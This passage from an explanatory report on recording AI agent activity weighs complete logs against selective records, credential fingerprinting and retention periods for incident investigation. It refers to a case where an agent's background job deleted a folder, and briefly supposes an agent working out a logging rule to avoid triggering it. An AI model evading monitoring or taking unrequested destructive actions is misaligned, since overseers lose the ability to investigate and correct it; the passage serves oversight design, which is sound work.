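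Complete records can also reveal trade secrets, such as a company's standing instructions or training methods. Ezell and colleagues add that uncertainty about liability may discourage companies from documenting incidents in detail. A company may therefore prefer to keep records only briefly, even when storage is cheap.

Logs can contain passwords and access tokens, for example when an agent includes one in a tool call. The scaffold should replace each credential with a fingerprint made with a secret key. An investigator could still see that two requests used the same credential, but could not use the credential themselves.

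### Recording everything or only some actions

Selective recording reduces all these problems. A firm can protect a few thousand short records more carefully than millions of transcripts, and a person can realistically read the short records. Selective recording also subjects fewer customers and employees to surveillance for an investigation that may never happen.

Someone has to choose what to record before knowing what will go wrong. In the storage case, a rule that covered only deletions would have missed the agent's decision to start the job. A firm that keeps only the runs with deletions also has no other runs to compare them with, so it can't tell whether starting background jobs was unusual for this agent. An agent that can work out the selection rule might also avoid triggering it.

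A firm can combine the two approaches by keeping complete logs for a short time and minimal records for much longer, along with a random sample of ordinary runs. Ezell and colleagues similarly recommend keeping complete logs for a default period, which a company can extend for an investigation. They suggest a longer period from the start where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, such as when agents make purchases or help with financial decisions.

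If the firm in the storage case had kept complete logs for 90 days and minimal records for two years, it would have known in September that the agent's background job had deleted the folder. But it would no longer have had the instructions and reasoning that might have explained why the agent started the job.
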